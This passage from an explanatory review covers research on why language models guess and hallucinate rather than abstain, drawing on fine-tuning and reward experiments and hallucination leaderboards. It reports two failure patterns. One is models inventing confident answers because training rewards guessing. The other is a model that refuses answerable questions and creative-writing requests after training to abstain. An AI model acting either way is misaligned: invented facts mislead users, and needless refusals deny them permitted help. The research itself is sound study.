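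The grading argument can explain why guessing is common, but not why one company's model guesses more than another's, because all developers face much the same public tests. A model trained only to do well on these tests would never decline, yet many models do. The rewards that developers use in training are a more direct cause. As *Honesty over Accuracy* points out, standard reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model no more reward for abstaining than for being wrong.

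### Training on facts a model doesn't know

Example answers can also teach a model to guess. If they contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, it may learn to give specific answers without any basis for them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model thousands of questions generated from Wikidata, prompting it with ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

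The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done little harm. By 50 passes, the model had memorized them and was giving wrong answers to questions it could answer before. In a copy trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts fell from 96% to 56% between those two points.

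These copies always answered, so the experiment measured lost accuracy but couldn't show whether the model tends to guess rather than decline. In a follow-up, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The resulting model declined 41% of the test questions and got 62% of the others right. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

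In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that how unfamiliar examples are labeled in fine-tuning largely determines how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia. As questions became less familiar, a copy trained on the true answer to every question guessed more, while a copy trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's tendency to decline no longer depended on familiarity.

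Rewards had the same effect. One version of the model got +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing was never worse than abstaining. Another had the same scores except that abstaining earned 0, so answering was worthwhile only when the model's confidence p exceeded 0.6, the point at which 2p − 3(1 − p) becomes positive. On unfamiliar questions, the first version guessed and the second declined. Since both came from the same base model, this is strong evidence that training can determine whether a model guesses or declines.

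Kang and colleagues also warn about reward models, which developers train to score answers so that people don't have to read them all. A reward model lacks obscure facts too. If it gives high scores to claims it can't check, training teaches the chat model to invent details on obscure subjects.

### Forgetting or learning to guess

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the loss of accuracy on known facts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but they doubt that learned guessing is the main cause. They trained a Qwen model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If unknown facts simply taught the model to guess, both kinds should have done similar harm. Training on a million invented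 places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points when the places had realistic names, and by no more than 4 when they had codes.

Their explanation is interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan there. This is good evidence about why models forget facts they once knew. It doesn't explain why they answer questions about facts they never learned, which is what Kang and colleagues studied, so both accounts could be right.

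The mix of training examples matters, as well as the number of unknown facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. When all the facts of one kind were new, such as every person's university, accuracy on other facts of that kind fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts of the same kind in the training data made the drop smaller.

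In a later experiment with ordinary chat data, *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke example answers into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3 4B could already recall each one. They then made three training sets with different shares of known claims, asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people, and checked the biographies against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Supported, as a share of claims checked |
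|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Becker and colleagues trained versions of one small model on datasets that all contained the same 302 refusals, yet one version declined 214 biographies and another declined four. The likely reason is that refusals teach a model when to decline only if the other examples stay within what it knows. If half the claims in those examples are also unknown to the model, the training data doesn't distinguish the questions it should decline from the ones it should answer. The training answers also differed somewhat in length, and the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

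### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models declined to answer less often than ordinary chat models. Their test combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

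One study compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy. Giving one of the models more room to reason raised its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem can't be solved, but often fail to act on it.

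Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in reinforcement learning leads some models to guess. They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The model mostly got better at declining to answer when it learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Similar training may encourage other kinds of invention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on school maths problems made models more likely to try to use software tools they didn't have.

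However, most of the questions in AbstentionBench are unanswerable, so they are only a rough guide to how models handle rare facts. A model that assumes a weight for the dog is making a different mistake from one that invents a birthplace. The models it tested are also all well over a year old.

Later results suggest that the loss of abstention is avoidable. Becker and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3 7B on the same 500 biographies. The model declined 9 after training on example answers, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward also improved abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention with a system prompt that described when to decline, and the models' refusals remained nearly as accurate.

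### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis's test of specialist knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. Its net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. This is the penalty rule with t set to 0.5, since a wrong answer loses one point.

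The table combines the current leaderboard with two earlier ones, both from Artificial Analysis. For the two OpenAI and two Claude models, the last two columns are calculated from accuracy and net score. Some figures are upper limits because only the leading models' scores are available.

| Model | Correct | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
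| GPT-5.5 (earlier leaderboard) | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (later leaderboard) | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra (same leaderboard as Fable 5.1) | at most 65% | 44 | at most 21% | at most 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (current) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (current) | at most 66% | at most 64 | at most 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2's share of correct answers is at least 13 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's. But when Fable doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time, while Gemini almost always declines or gives a partly right answer. Among slightly older models, Fable 5.1 was also more accurate than GPT-6 Astra but had a higher hallucination rate.

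Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score. With t at 0.9, each wrong answer would subtract nine points, and Fable's score would fall to about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini would do better even if it got only 6% of the questions right. This assumes that the models would give the same answers under the harsher rule, but Fable might well decline more often if its instructions mentioned the penalty.

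The behavior of a developer's models can also change within a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because of its low hallucination rate, while the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models depended more on accuracy. Claude now leads on accuracy instead. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8% on the current leaderboard, lower than that of most far more capable models.

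### GPT-5 with and without browsing

Reasoning models from one company can differ just as widely. In the system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI gives hallucination rates for biographies written with and without web access.

| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Without browsing, o4-mini's rate was ten times that of gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model invents. Browsing cut the gap from 34 percentage points to about four, so most of the difference appeared when the models had to rely on memory. GPT-5 may have known more about the people, or it may have left out details it didn't know. The rates don't show which, because a model can lower its rate by writing a shorter biography.

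Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can browse, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing if the search finds nothing useful.

### The cost of declining more often

A model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones imperfectly, so raising the confidence threshold for answering removes some right answers along with the wrong ones. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, measured this loss by training Qwen3 4B on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied only the reward for abstaining.

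If a model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 point for a wrong one, and gets r points for abstaining, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is greater than (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
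| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When the reward for declining is −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing right among four options, so declining is never expected to score better than guessing, and the model never declined. From the lowest reward to the highest, wrong answers fell by 29 percentage points and correct ones by about 13. The early increases removed wrong answers with less loss of correct ones. Raising the reward from −0.5 to −0.25 cut wrong answers by six points and correct ones by less than one. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

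The right reward for abstaining depends on the model. Granite 3.3 2B, a smaller model from IBM, declined every question when abstaining earned 0.3. It had been right on less than half of them before training, so declining everything scored better than answering everything, and it apparently hadn't learned to tell which questions to answer. On open-ended maths problems, by contrast, it almost never said "I don't know" to begin with, so there were almost no abstentions for the training to reward.

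Becker and colleagues found a similar loss in longer answers. In their biography comparison, the model trained only on known claims made about 1,600 fewer supported claims than the model trained on an even mixture, but also roughly 4,000 fewer unsupported ones. Someone drafting a reference article would probably accept that trade, while someone looking for leads to check might prefer the longer list of claims.

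Another of their models, also trained to stay within its knowledge, declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% after standard training. But 29% of its refusals in that test were of answerable questions, up from 21% with standard training. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where refusing prevented no factual errors.

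A model that is unsure of the exact answer can sometimes give a less specific one instead of guessing or declining. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is unsure of a date could still answer "Sometime in autumn". Many people would find that useful, but a test that accepts only the exact date would give it zero, the same as a wrong answer.
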